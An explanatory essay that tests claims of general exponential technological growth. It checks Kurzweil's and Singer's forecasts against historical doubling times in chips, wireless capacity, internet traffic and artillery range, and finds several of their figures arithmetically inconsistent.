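# Do exponential trends in computing, communications and weapons extend to robotics and AI?

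## The claim of general exponential growth and its arithmetic

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each equal period of time. Several twentieth-century technologies came close to doing this for decades. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, a trend called Moore's law after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel. By the end of the century, radio links and the internet's trunk lines carried far more data than before, and weapons had greater range and accuracy. Some writers see these trends as cases of one general pattern and infer that robots and artificial intelligence (AI) will follow it too. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its most general form. P. W. Singer, a political scientist then at the Brookings Institution, applied it to war.

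### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, a process that speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for making the next. Kurzweil holds that this applies to all technology and that information technology is only where it can be measured most precisely. The main evidence is a chart of the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines, from the equipment of the 1890 US census to the personal computers of the 1990s. Other charts cover computer memory, communications and the number of internet hosts. Kurzweil also claims that the rate of exponential growth is itself rising, with computing speed per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of the essay.

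The essay includes a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give dW/dt = kW, and the solution of that equation is an exponential. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, and the result is what Kurzweil calls a "double exponential". (He prints the solution with the square of time in the exponent, which is a slower curve, but the formula he fits to the data has the proper form.)

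The result depends almost entirely on the second assumption. If doubling computing power added less than twice as much useful knowledge per year, growth would be slower than exponential. W is knowledge about building computers, so the model does not apply to motors, batteries or gun barrels. Kurzweil relies on the analogy with evolution for those.

In a talk that the Long Now Foundation (2005) summarised, Kurzweil said that everything in information technology doubles every 12 to 15 months. He extended this trend to other fields by adding that information technology was coming to encompass everything else. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, he has repeatedly predicted that AI will be able to do whatever a human can by 2029, and that merging with machines will increase human intelligence a billion-fold by 2045.

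### Singer's version

Singer (2009) made the case for military robots in the book *Wired for War*, whose fourth chapter is titled "To Infinity and Beyond: The Power of Exponential Trends". He writes that one transistor cost about five dollars in 1965, and that by 2005 the same sum bought five million. The cost of storing data was halving roughly every fifteen months. Singer then explains why gains in one field should reach another. Cheap microchips made portable electronics affordable, consumers bought digital cameras in huge numbers, and the cost of fitting a robot with the same cameras fell by as much as 75 percent. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, calls this "riding someone else's exponentials".

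This argument is better than the analogy with evolution because its mechanism can be checked, but it is also narrower. A 75 percent fall in price is two halvings, in one component. How much the whole robot benefits depends on what share of its cost and limitations comes from parts that follow exponential trends in other fields.

Some years before Singer, ABC News' column *Welcome to Moore's War* also applied Moore's law to war, declaring that the US military had "jumped aboard Moore's Law". An article in War on the Rocks states a more careful version from the military research literature, that many technologies besides chips follow a similar law of exponential growth.

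### Doubling times, logarithmic plots and S-curves

The doubling time is the time that a quantity growing at a constant percentage rate takes to double. If it is *d* years, after *t* years the quantity has multiplied by 2^(t/d). Ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand, twenty by about a million and thirty by about a billion. A quantity that doubles every two years grows by about 41 percent a year, and one that doubles every five years grows by about 15 percent a year.

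Modest errors in the doubling time produce enormous errors in a long forecast, because the doubling time is in the exponent. Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with the story of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway through the board, the inventor has about four billion grains, one large field's worth. The full board comes to 18 million trillion grains.

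Such numbers are hard to read on an ordinary chart. Kurzweil's example is the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s and from 20 million to 80 million over two years a decade later. On a chart tall enough for the later figures, the earlier rise is invisible. On a logarithmic plot, each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same number, usually ten, so both fourfold rises have the same height. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. The line bends upward if that rate rises and flattens if it falls.

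The logarithmic plot also removes the "knee" at which an exponential seems to take off. An exponential has no such point, because it grows at the same percentage rate everywhere, and the apparent bend moves when the scale of the axis changes. But on a logarithmic axis that covers fifteen or twenty powers of ten, a twofold error is barely visible, so long charts of this kind look tidier than the underlying data.

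A straight line on a logarithmic plot also doesn't show whether growth will continue. Many processes follow an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off near a limit. In the standard (logistic) version, the proportional growth rate is r(1 − x/K), where *x* is the present level, *K* the limit and *r* the initial growth rate. Growth runs at 99 percent of its initial rate at 1 percent of the limit, 90 percent at 10 percent of the limit, and half at the halfway point. Someone with noisy data from the bottom tenth of the curve therefore sees an exponential and has almost no information about where the limit lies. Raising the limit tenfold delays the levelling-off by only 3.3 doubling times, which is less than seven years for a technology that doubles every two years.

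Kurzweil accepts all this for any single method. He called Moore's law an S-curve and expected it to end no later than 2019. But he claims that a new method, such as three-dimensional circuits, takes over each time an old one flattens, so that the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential. His forecast therefore depends on each new method being ready in time.

### The billion-fold forecast

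Singer (2009), presenting *Wired for War* at the Carnegie Council that February, said that microchips double in computing power every two years, so robots would have a billion times more computing power within 25 years. He stressed that he literally meant the power of an iPhone multiplied by a billion. In *Military robots and the future of war* (2009), a TED talk from the same month, the figure was "close to a billion", according to the transcript DefenceTalk published. Jordan, in *Predators?*, reports the same forecast from a talk to the Air Force Association. In a later interview, Brookings' *Rise of the Machines*, Singer gave the doubling time as 18 months but still forecast a billion-fold increase in 25 years.

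Neither doubling time yields that figure.

| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Growth in 25 years | Time to grow a billion-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Singer's Carnegie Council talk | about 5,800-fold | 60 years |
| 21.6 months | Transistors per dollar, 1965–2005, from Singer's chapter | about 15,000-fold | 54 years |
| 18 months | Singer's later interview with ABC News | about 100,000-fold | 45 years |
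| 15 months | Data storage per dollar, from Singer's chapter | about 1 million-fold | 37 years |
| 12 months | Kurzweil's rate for computing per dollar in 2001 | about 34 million-fold | 30 years |
| 10 months | The rate that the forecast needs | about 1 billion-fold | 25 years |

Kurzweil points out that smaller transistors also switch faster, so twice as many of them at twice the speed quadruple computing power every two years. Even with this yearly doubling, the billion-fold forecast is thirty times too high. Kurzweil's fitted curve comes closer to the forecast because its doubling time keeps shrinking, from about 13 months in 2009 to under 10 months in 2034. It gives roughly 140-million-fold growth over those 25 years and reaches a billion-fold around 2036. The forecast is therefore much closer to this curve than to the law Singer cited for it. It may have come from the curve, but that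 is a guess.

Singer (2009), in *A Defense Force of Terminators is Almost Here*, a newspaper commentary on Australia's defence plans, moved the billion-fold increase forward to 2030. He added that if Moore's law ran at only a hundredth of its past pace, computers would be "a mere" million times more powerful. TechRadar's *'When are the metal ones coming for me?'* reports him saying much the same. At a hundredth of the pace, a two-year doubling time becomes 200 years, and computers would improve by about 8 percent between 2009 and 2030. The million-fold gain in Singer's pessimistic case would need a doubling every 12 to 13 months, which is faster than Moore's law at its full pace.

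Defence writers had done this calculation correctly long before. In the early 1990s, Libicki noted that the number of instructions per second a dollar could buy had doubled every three years from 1950 to 1980 and every sixteen to twenty months after that. He expected a thousandfold improvement in sixteen years at the faster rate or thirty at the slower one.

Singer's point partly holds after the correction. A 5,800-fold increase in computing power would still be very large, and a planner in 2009 would have been badly wrong to assume that the robots of 2034 would run on 2009 computers. But the published figure is more than 170,000 times what a two-year doubling gives, and it applies only to the computer inside the robot.

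### Was it exponential, does the rate carry over, and will it last?

The general claim runs three questions together, and each needs its own evidence.

Even famous past trends can fail a statistical test for exponential growth. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* tested six long records of data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. All six failed the test for plain exponential growth but were consistent with growth in which doubling times keep getting shorter. This result favours Kurzweil's double exponential as a description of the past, although the researchers took it as a reason to doubt that such trends are sustainable.

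The answer also depends on the performance measure, the number chosen to represent how good a technology is. Kurzweil says the power of wireless communication doubles every 10 to 11 months. Amaya and Magee (2008), in *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport*, found that spectral efficiency, the data rate a radio link gets from a given slice of spectrum, rose by about 15 percent a year over more than a century. Both trends are exponential, but over 25 years the first gives about 400-million-fold growth and the second about 33-fold. Kott and Leslie (2019) studied small arms as an example of a family of technologies for which a performance measure is difficult or even impossible to formulate.

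Kurzweil's critics have most strongly challenged the idea that the rate of one technology carries over to another. The *Singularity draft review* (2005), on the academic blog Crooked Timber, dismissed his appeal to nanotechnology as mostly hype and took only his appeal to Moore's law seriously. A reader on the forum LessWrong, in a *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, suspected him of picking favourable examples and said that many technologies had not followed his law. A list of exponential trends, however long, cannot answer that objection unless the compiler chose the technologies without knowing how they had performed.

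MIT Technology Review's *The Other Exponentials* (2004) illustrates the risk of assuming that a trend will last. A $400 iPod held 10 gigabytes in 2003 and 20 gigabytes in early 2004. From those two points, the article projected annual doubling for twenty years, which would lead to a pocket device with 20 petabytes. The highest-capacity iPhone on sale in 2024 held one terabyte, a twenty-thousandth of the projected amount, and cost much more than $400.

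### Inputs, performance, numbers and effects

Forecasts of this kind also tend to switch between four quantities. An input is something that goes into a machine or its development, such as computing power or money. Performance is what the machine can do on some measure, such as how far it flies or how often it identifies an object correctly. The number of units in use depends on production and sales. Practical effect is the difference the machines make to economic output or the outcome of a battle.

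All four can grow at different rates, and exponential growth in one need not produce exponential growth in the next. Suppose a robot's score on some task rises by one point each time its computing power doubles. If computing power grows exponentially, the score rises only linearly, and a billion-fold increase in computing power adds about thirty points.

On a single page of *Wired for War*, Singer moves from the price of transistors to the number of chips Intel had made, the computing power of musical refrigerator magnets, and the spread of robots. In the book's opening note, Singer writes that the trajectory of growth in robot numbers matters more than the numbers themselves. Franklin Rosenblatt, an army lawyer who reviewed the book, listed as findings in one sentence that robots were doubling in number every nine months and that exponential advances in computing could soon lead to robots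 that think and feel. The doubling is about procurement and has no bearing on whether robots will think or feel.

Kurzweil knew that more input does not automatically bring better performance. His 2001 essay states that human-level intelligence requires software as well as enough hardware. He was less cautious about effects, and in an early forecast he inferred from exponential trends in computing and communications that computers would "disappear" by 2009, with displays written directly onto the retina.

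The effects of a technology have often lagged well behind its performance. Fourie's *What is Funny about Moore's Law?* recalls that economists in the late 1980s were puzzled by slow productivity growth during a computer boom. Robert Solow quipped that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the historian Paul David looked for a similar delay in the history of the electric dynamo. Between 2000 and 2018, a two-year doubling would have increased the number of transistors on a chip about 500-fold, but Brookings (2018) judged that most military innovation in that period had not been revolutionary. Remotely piloted aircraft had changed a great deal, while missile defence, most anti-submarine warfare and most infantry combat remained about as hard as before.

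## Growth rates in chips, radio and internet backbones

Most of the trends that Kurzweil and Singer relied on come from computer chips, radio links and internet backbones, which engineers have tracked for decades. All three improved exponentially for long stretches, but the rate depended on the period and the performance measure. Several of the trends had slowed by the time *Wired for War* came out in 2009.

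### Moore's law

Moore's law began as an observation about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon over more of them, but it also makes a defect that ruins the chip more likely. Each manufacturing technology therefore has a number of components per chip at which the cost per component is lowest. In 1965 that number was about 50. The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts that Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five such numbers from 1959 to 1964. The line showed the number doubling every 12 months, and he extended it to 65,000 components in 1975.

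The forecast came true. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) explained the growth. Since 1959 the number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which largely meant wasting less of the surface on wiring and isolation. Designers can remove that waste only once, and Moore thought at most another factor of four remained. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by 1980.

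Moore's figures support this. The 65,000-fold rise is 16 doublings in 16 years, and nearly seven of them came from cleverness. The other nine, over the same period, average one every 21 months. The slowdown came early because a new kind of memory chip that he had counted on failed commercially. Component counts fell short of his forecast, but he was right about the new rate.

The measure changed along with the rate. In 1965 Moore counted the components on the chips with the lowest cost per component, and in 1975 he counted those on the most complex chips available. His 1975 chart had no chips from 1965 to 1968 because none came close to the complexity that manufacturing allowed. In the 1980s engineers usually applied Moore's law to memory chips, whose density doubled about every 26 months. They later applied it to processors as well. The often-quoted figure of 18 months is usually traced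 to David House, an Intel executive who was talking about performance. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019) reports that Moore denied giving that figure, and that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every 24 months over 40 years.

Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor had 208 billion in 2024, which is a doubling every two years for 53 years. The Computer History Museum calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chipmakers and their suppliers planned around it and kept up the pace with a steeply rising research effort. A technology is less likely to follow the same path if its makers have no such shared target and no comparable market to pay for meeting it.

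### Dennard scaling and the end of faster clocks

For about thirty years, making transistors smaller also made them faster. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* quotes Moore's 1965 remark that shrinking a circuit lets it run faster for the same power per unit area. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rule, now called Dennard scaling, in 1974.

Suppose a new manufacturing process shrinks every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by a factor *k*. The transistor takes up 1/k² of its old area. Its capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, falls to 1/k of its old value, and it can switch *k* times as often. Its switching power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so it falls to (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k² of its old value. Power and area fall by the same factor, so each square millimetre gives off no more heat. With *k* at 1.4, a typical step between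 generations, the same area holds twice as many transistors, each 40 percent faster, for the same power.

The rule failed in the mid-2000s because voltages could not keep falling. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the leakage rises exponentially as designers lower the voltage at which the transistor turns on. If the voltage stays constant, the power per transistor becomes (1/k) × 1 × k = 1, so each transistor uses as much power as its larger predecessor, and the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation. Chipmakers avoided this mainly by no longer raising the clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs per second.

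The clock speed of Intel's processors rose from 0.74 megahertz in 1971 to 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, doubling every 2.7 years. In 2024 the company's fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, so the doubling time since 2004 was about 27 years. At the earlier rate, it would have passed 500 gigahertz. Transistor counts kept rising, and designers used the extra transistors to add processor cores, which help only when a program can divide its work among them.

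Kurzweil's fourfold gain in computing power every two years depended on Dennard scaling. Clock speeds had stopped doubling more than four years before Singer made his billion-fold forecast.

One response was to measure speed differently. *Wireless Communications in the Massively Broadband Era* compares a 1991 personal computer, which ran at about 10 megahertz, with one from 22 years later and finds a thousandfold gain in "equivalent clock speed", which adds up the work of several cores. This is a reasonable measure of the machine's total capacity, but a program that runs on one core gains much less.

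Growth in energy efficiency also slowed. In 2011, Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, a trend that became known as Koomey's law. Koomey later found that the doubling time since 2000 was closer to 2.6 years. Over a decade, the older rate gives an 80-fold gain and the newer one a 14-fold gain. The difference matters for a robot, which has to carry its own battery and get rid of its heat.

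### Chips in 2025 and 2026

Whether Moore's law still holds depends on what counts as a chip. Nvidia's A100 processor had 54 billion transistors on one piece of silicon in 2020. Its Rubin processor of 2026 has 336 billion, on two pieces that work as one. Transistors per processor therefore doubled every 2.3 years, close to the historical rate, while transistors per piece of silicon doubled every 3.7 years. Live Science's *Computer scientist lays out 'Moore's law'* mentions a chip with 4 trillion transistors, unveiled in 2024, but it is an extreme case because it takes up most of a silicon wafer that would normally yield dozens of large chips.

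Growth in density has slowed more than growth in either count. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, reports that density for a typical mixture of logic, memory and analogue circuits rose about 30 percent between the 5-nanometre process of 2020 and the 3-nanometre process that followed, then at least 15 percent more with the 2-nanometre process that entered volume production in late 2025. These names no longer correspond to the size of anything on the chip. The two gains together come to about 50 percent in five and a half years, a rate at which density doubles every nine or ten years.

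Computing per dollar has done better, because designers can tailor a chip to the work it does. Epoch AI, a research group, examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that arithmetic speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. The world's stock of AI chips has grown far faster, mainly because manufacturers have sold many more of them. Prices can also rise for a while, as they did for memory chips, which became much more expensive from late 2025 when demand from AI data centres exceeded supply.

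### Cooper's law and the building of cells

Martin Cooper led the Motorola team that built the first handheld cell phone and later ran the antenna maker ArrayComm. His law is that wireless capacity has doubled every 30 months since Guglielmo Marconi's first transmissions in the 1890s. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Martin Cooper* (2008), he says that Marconi's transatlantic signal occupied practically all the usable spectrum and carried about one bit every six seconds, so the whole planet had room for two or three conversations at once. For several later dates, he estimated how many conversations the Earth's surface could hold if people used all the available spectrum with the best technique of the day. He found a million-fold gain in the first 50 years and another in the next 50.

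This measures potential capacity, since nobody has filled the planet with transmitters. Cooper also found that the price of sending a bit had halved every three and a half years. Over a century, the two rates give a trillion-fold gain in capacity but only a 400-million-fold gain in bits sent per dollar.

Chandrasekhar, Andrews and Gatherer (2008), in *Femtocell Networks*, quote Cooper's law and divide the million-fold gain since 1957 among its causes. They assign each cause a round-number factor without deriving it.

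| Source of the gain since 1957 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Wider spectrum | 25 | 4.6 |
| Division of the spectrum into narrower slices | 5 | 2.3 |
| Better modulation (ways of encoding data on the wave) | 5 | 2.3 |
| Smaller cells and shorter distances | 1,600 | 10.6 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |

A cell is the area one base station serves. Cells far enough apart can use the same frequencies at the same time, so shrinking cells lets the same spectrum carry more calls. On these figures, smaller cells accounted for more than half of the doublings in capacity. Without them, capacity would have grown about 625-fold in 50 years, doubling every five and a half years.

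A limit that Claude Shannon derived in 1948 explains why cells mattered so much. A channel of width *W* hertz can carry at most W × log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second without error, where S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise. A one-megahertz channel with a signal 15 times as strong as the noise can carry 4 megabits per second. To carry 8 megabits in the same spectrum, the signal has to be 255 times as strong. Andrews (2011), in lecture slides on cellular capacity, adds interference from other transmitters, the number *n* of separate streams that multiple antennas can send at once, and the number *K* of users who share a base station. Each user then gets at most

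(nW/K) × log₂(1 + signal/(interference + noise)).

Capacity grows only logarithmically with signal strength, spectrum is expensive, and *n* has a small practical limit. Building more base stations lowers *K*, which raises each user's share in direct proportion.

A large part of Cooper's exponential came from installing more equipment, and a single radio link improved much less. The added base stations also cost money to run. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite operating costs of $60,000 a year for a full-sized cell and $200 a year for a femtocell, a small base station that a customer installs at home. The femtocell is cheap partly because the customer provides the site, the electricity and the wired internet connection.

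Digital cellular supports the same point. Cooper complained in RCR Wireless News' *ArrayComm leader says industry still lacks maturity* that engineers had promised 10 to 40 times the capacity of analogue networks and delivered 2.6 times. He was selling antennas as an alternative, but IEEE Spectrum's *The End of Spectrum Scarcity* gives a similar figure, about three times as many calls. Radio is only partly an independent example of exponential growth, because some of its progress comes from chips. Modern receivers measure the incoming signal hundreds of millions of times a second and process the measurements digitally, and the National Academies attributed much of the recent progress in radio to cheap digital logic.

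Cooper predicted in Communications of the ACM that capacity would keep growing at the same pace for another century, increasing a further trillion-fold. Most engineers who planned for even a thousandfold gain expected to need many more cells. Andrews thought that over the 2010s antennas might at best multiply capacity by 4 to 8, and conventional spectrum by 2 to 3. Converge Digest, a trade publication, estimated that four further signal-processing techniques would each add about 20 percent, together roughly doubling capacity.

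Small cells spread more slowly than forecast. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cited a forecast of more than 32 million femtocells by 2012. According to Ding (2017), in *On the Fundamental Characteristics of Ultra-Dense Small Cell Networks*, operators and customers had installed just over 14 million small cells of all kinds by February 2016, 12 million of them in homes. According to a later analyst's column in RCR Wireless News, *Full-power, mid-band spectrum licensing is vital to accommodate cellular data traffic growth*, operators had little room to add cells across whole national networks. They were reusing spectrum with large antenna arrays that aim a separate beam at each user. Growth in demand has slowed too. Ding cited a prediction that mobile traffic would grow 47 percent a year towards 2030, but by 2025 the equipment maker Ericsson measured growth of around 20 percent.

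### Three measures of wireless progress

Amaya and Magee used the published specifications of radio systems since 1895. A single exponential was a poor fit for throughput, the highest speed of one link. Two exponentials fitted much better, with growth of 5 percent a year until cellular networks arrived in 1979 and 51 percent a year after that. Coverage density, the data rate per square metre, rose at 33 percent a year throughout. Spectral efficiency, described earlier, rose at about 15 percent a year.

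These percentages are coefficients in a continuous exponential, so annual growth is somewhat higher. The 51 percent coefficient, for example, corresponds to growth of 67 percent a year. The doubling times are 13.4 and then 1.4 years for throughput, 2.1 years for coverage density and 4.5 years for spectral efficiency. With continuous growth, spectral efficiency rises about 47-fold over 25 years, compared with 33-fold if 15 percent is compounded once a year.

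The published statistics imply that the throughput line before 1979 is fitted to only four systems. Amaya (2008), in *A Functional Approach for Studying Technological Progress*, the thesis on which the paper is based, writes that growth started slowly because engineers were trying to transmit voices at all and gave little thought to capacity. The data are also peak speeds under ideal conditions, and the lines are fitted only to the record-holders.

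Amaya and Magee forecast that by 2015 the best systems would reach 10 gigabits per second and 30 bits per second per hertz. Standards of that time came close on paper, with the fastest Wi-Fi allowing about 7 gigabits per second and the cellular standard LTE-Advanced targeting a peak of 30 bits per second per hertz. Throughput then fell behind the trend, which leads to about one terabit per second in 2024. Wi-Fi 7, that year's standard, has a theoretical maximum of about 46 gigabits per second. They hesitated to forecast coverage density because a cell smaller than a person is of little use.

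### Traffic on internet backbones

People often confuse traffic, installed capacity and the speed of a single link when they describe the internet's growth. Traffic is the data people send. Capacity is how much data the installed lines could carry, and it jumps whenever an operator adds equipment. The speed of one link depends on the electronics at its ends and the physics of the cable.

Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) found in *Growth of the Internet* that internet traffic doubled every three or four months only in 1995 and 1996, although the telecommunications industry widely believed in the late 1990s that it was still growing that fast. Monthly traffic on US backbones rose from 1 terabyte in December 1990 to about 16 in December 1994, doubling every year. By December 1996 it had reached about 1,500 terabytes, doubling every 3.7 months. Traffic then doubled roughly every year, reaching 20,000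 to 35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000. The average doubling time over the whole decade was about eight months, but traffic did not grow at that rate in any of these three periods.

Coffman and Odlyzko counted any growth in internet traffic between 70 and 150 percent a year as roughly an annual doubling, which allows doubling times from 9 to 16 months. The popular claim that traffic was doubling every three months was far outside that range. They calculated that if traffic had grown that fast from the end of 1994, by the end of 2000 each of 150 million American users would have been receiving about 5 megabits per second around the clock, when most of them had dial-up modems.

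An earlier case of the same mistake involved modems. The number of modems in the United States grew about 60 percent a year from 1965 to 1970, a rate that would have led to 200 billion of them by 2000. Growth fell to between 25 and 30 percent a year in the 1970s, much as forecasters at the time had expected.

Traffic is also a poor guide to value. At the end of 2000, American cell phones generated about 1,500 terabytes a month, a small fraction of the traffic on the internet backbones. Cell phone companies still took in $49 billion that year, while internet connections brought in less than $25 billion.

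Internet traffic did not keep doubling every year through the 2000s, although Coffman and Odlyzko had thought it reasonably could. According to a column on the economics site VoxEU, traffic doubled every 20 months between 2001 and 2017. That is 64-fold growth over ten years, compared with more than a thousandfold for annual doubling. The column also cites an estimate by the network equipment maker Cisco that traffic would grow 24 percent a year from 2016 to 2021. Its conclusion that traffic would double three times in those five years does not follow, because at 24 percent a year traffic doubles every 3.2 years and would not quite triple in five.

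### Installed capacity

The myth about traffic led companies to build far too much network capacity. In the 1990s, the technology writer George Gilder predicted that data transmission would go on doubling every six months, which became known as Gilder's law. VoxEU reports that transmission speeds did double at that rate for a few years. Investors paid for fibre because they expected demand to fill it, and the telecommunications crash of 2000 came when they realised that capacity greatly exceeded traffic.

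Coffman and Odlyzko give an example of how growth in capacity could be mistaken for growth in demand. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled its transatlantic link from 45 to 90 megabits per second. A press release announced afternoon usage of more than 80 megabits per second, suggesting that users had filled the new line within days. But the network's statistics showed that daily traffic from the United States had risen by less than a third. Average weekday use of the link fell from nearly 60 percent of capacity to about 35 percent.

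Capacity now grows much more slowly. TeleGeography, a firm that surveys network operators, put the growth of international internet bandwidth at a little over 20 percent a year in the mid-2020s, which means it doubles every three to four years. That growth is still exponential, but its doubling time is six or seven times longer than under Gilder's law.

### The speed of one link and the Shannon limit

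Phil Edholm, Nortel's chief technology officer, compared the speeds of cellular networks, home connections and office cables. *Edholm's Law of Bandwidth*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2004, describes his law that all three rise along roughly parallel exponential curves. The article forecast that within about five years cell phones would reach 1 megabit per second, Wi-Fi 10 megabits and office desktops 1 gigabit. Each speed was ten times that of 2004 or somewhat less, and a tenfold gain in five years is a doubling every 18 months.

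The same article contains an arithmetic error that makes the trend look more like the popular version of Moore's law. Hossein Eslambolchi, the president of AT&T Labs, cited the rise in home connection speeds from 1,200 bits per second in 1980 to over 1 megabit per second in 2001 as proof that speeds double every 18 months. A thousandfold rise in 21 years is a doubling every 25 months. Doubling every 18 months would have brought home connections to about 20 megabits per second by 2001.

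The forecasts for cell phones and office cables were about right for 2009, but office cable speeds then stopped rising. On Edholm's curve they would have reached 1 terabit per second by 2024, but most office desktops still connected at 1 gigabit because few office workers needed more. Edholm had foreseen that users might one day have enough speed, though he expected this to end the use of cables altogether.

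Gerald Butters of Lucent observed in the late 1990s that the data a single optical fibre in the backbone could carry was doubling every nine months, a trend known as Butters's law. Most of the gain came from sending many colours of light through one fibre at once, each carrying its own data. Growth slowed once engineers had packed the colours tightly together, and since the early 2000s the capacity of new systems has grown by roughly 20 percent a year.

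Shannon's formula explains much of the slowdown. Ordinary amplifiers boost a band of colours about 5 terahertz wide, and light can carry two independent streams, one in each polarisation. If the signal is 31 times as strong as the noise, the limit is 2 × 5 × log₂(32), or 50 terabits per second. More power helps only up to a point, because intense light changes the optical properties of the glass, so the colours begin to distort one another. Each combination of fibre and distance has a best power level, and modern systems already operate close to the limit at that level.

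The remaining ways to add capacity are to use more colours of light or more fibre. In 2024 Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology sent 402 terabits per second through a standard fibre by using more than 37 terahertz of spectrum. In 2025 it sent about a petabit (1,000 terabits) per second over 1,800 kilometres through a fibre with 19 separate cores. Like building more radio cells, adding cores increases capacity in proportion to the equipment, and much of the cost grows with it.

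### Doubling times and what became of them

| Measure | Period | Doubling time | Source | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components on the most complex chips | 1959–1975 | 1 year | Moore | Slowed to about 2 years |
| Transistors per chip | About 40 years to the late 2010s | 2 years | Semiconductor History Museum of Japan | Measure changed: the pace nearly holds if joined pieces of silicon count as one chip |
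| Processor clock speed | 1971–2004 | 2.7 years | Intel's processors | Almost stopped |
| Computations per kilowatt-hour | 1946–2009 | 1.6 years | Koomey | Slowed to about 2.6 years from 2000 |
| Potential wireless capacity of the Earth | 1890s–2008 | 2.5 years | Computer History Museum | Over half of the doublings since 1957 came from smaller cells, which are now harder to add |
| Peak speed of a wireless link | 1895–1979, then 1979–2009 | 13.4 years, then 1.4 years | Amaya and Magee | Slowed after about 2015 |
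| Wireless spectral efficiency | 1901–2009 | 4.5 years | Amaya and Magee | Close to the forecast for 2015 on paper |
| Wireless coverage density | 1901–2009 | 2.1 years | Amaya and Magee | Limited by how small a useful cell can be |
| Speed of cellular, home and office connections | Around 2004 | 1.5 years | IEEE Spectrum | Office cables stopped at 1 gigabit per second |
| Data carried by one fibre | 1990s | 9 months | Butters | Slowed to about 4 years |
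| Data transmission speed | A few years in the 1990s | 6 months | VoxEU | Slowed; international capacity now doubles in 3 to 4 years |
| Traffic on US backbones | 1990–1994 and 1997–2000 | About 1 year, with 3 to 4 months in 1995–1996 | Coffman and Odlyzko | Slowed |
| Internet traffic | 2001–2017 | 20 months | VoxEU | Cisco forecast a doubling every 3.2 years for 2016–2021 |

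## Range, accuracy and firepower of weapons

Weapons are harder to rank than chips because gun designers must trade range, accuracy, rate of fire and weight against one another, and because a gun's effectiveness also depends on the enemy's countermeasures. Range and accuracy have the clearest records, and they improved in very different ways.

### Range of field artillery

The four guns below were standard in their day. The ranges are for ordinary shells without rockets or other aids.

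| Gun | Entered service | Maximum range |
|---|---|---|
| French 75 mm | 1897 | 8.5 km |
| British 25-pounder (88 mm) | 1940 | 12.3 km |
| FH-70 (155 mm), Britain, West Germany and Italy | 1978 | 24 km |
| PzH 2000 (155 mm), Germany | 1998 | 30 km |

Artillery range grew 3.5-fold in 101 years, doubling every 55 years. NATO armies were still buying guns of the 1998 type in 2026, so the doubling time measured to 2026 is about 70 years. The change from light guns to heavier ones hardly affects the result. A French 155 mm howitzer of 1917 reached 11.3 km, and the doubling time between it and the PzH 2000 is 58 years. Long-barrelled heavy guns improved at a similar pace. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study for the US Army, gives effective ranges of 15,000 yards for the French 155 mm gun of the First World War and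 20,000 yards for the American "Long Tom" of the Second.

Artillery range grows slowly because extending it takes a lot of energy. In a vacuum, a shell fired at 45 degrees travels v²/g, where *v* is its muzzle velocity and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At the PzH 2000's muzzle velocity of 945 metres per second, a shell would travel 91 km, but air resistance cuts that by two-thirds. Even without air, doubling the range takes 41 percent more velocity and twice the energy, and more powerful charges wear out barrels sooner.

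The Paris Gun sacrificed barrel life and accuracy for range. In March 1918 the German army began using it to shell Paris from about 120 km away, a range that standard guns would reach around 2110 at the rate in the table. The shells left the barrel at roughly 1,640 metres per second and climbed to about 40 km, where the thin air barely slowed them. Each shot wore away so much of the barrel that the crew had to fire numbered shells of increasing diameter. A barrel lasted about 60 shots, and the gunners could not aim at anything smaller than a city. The K 12, a German railway gun of the Second World War, had about the same range as the Paris Gun. The V-2 rocket of 1944 reached more than 300 km.

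Rockets have also extended the range of ordinary guns. In the late 1970s, a small motor in the base of the shell increased the range of American 155 mm howitzers from about 24 to 30 km. The guided Excalibur shell, which glides on small fins, reaches 40 km. In 2019 a PzH 2000 fired a rocket-assisted shell 67 km, and in 2020 an experimental American gun with a longer barrel hit a target at 70 km with Excalibur. With these shots included, range has doubled about every 40 years since 1897. The US Army cancelled the experimental gun in 2024 because its barrel wore out too quickly, as the Paris Gun's had.

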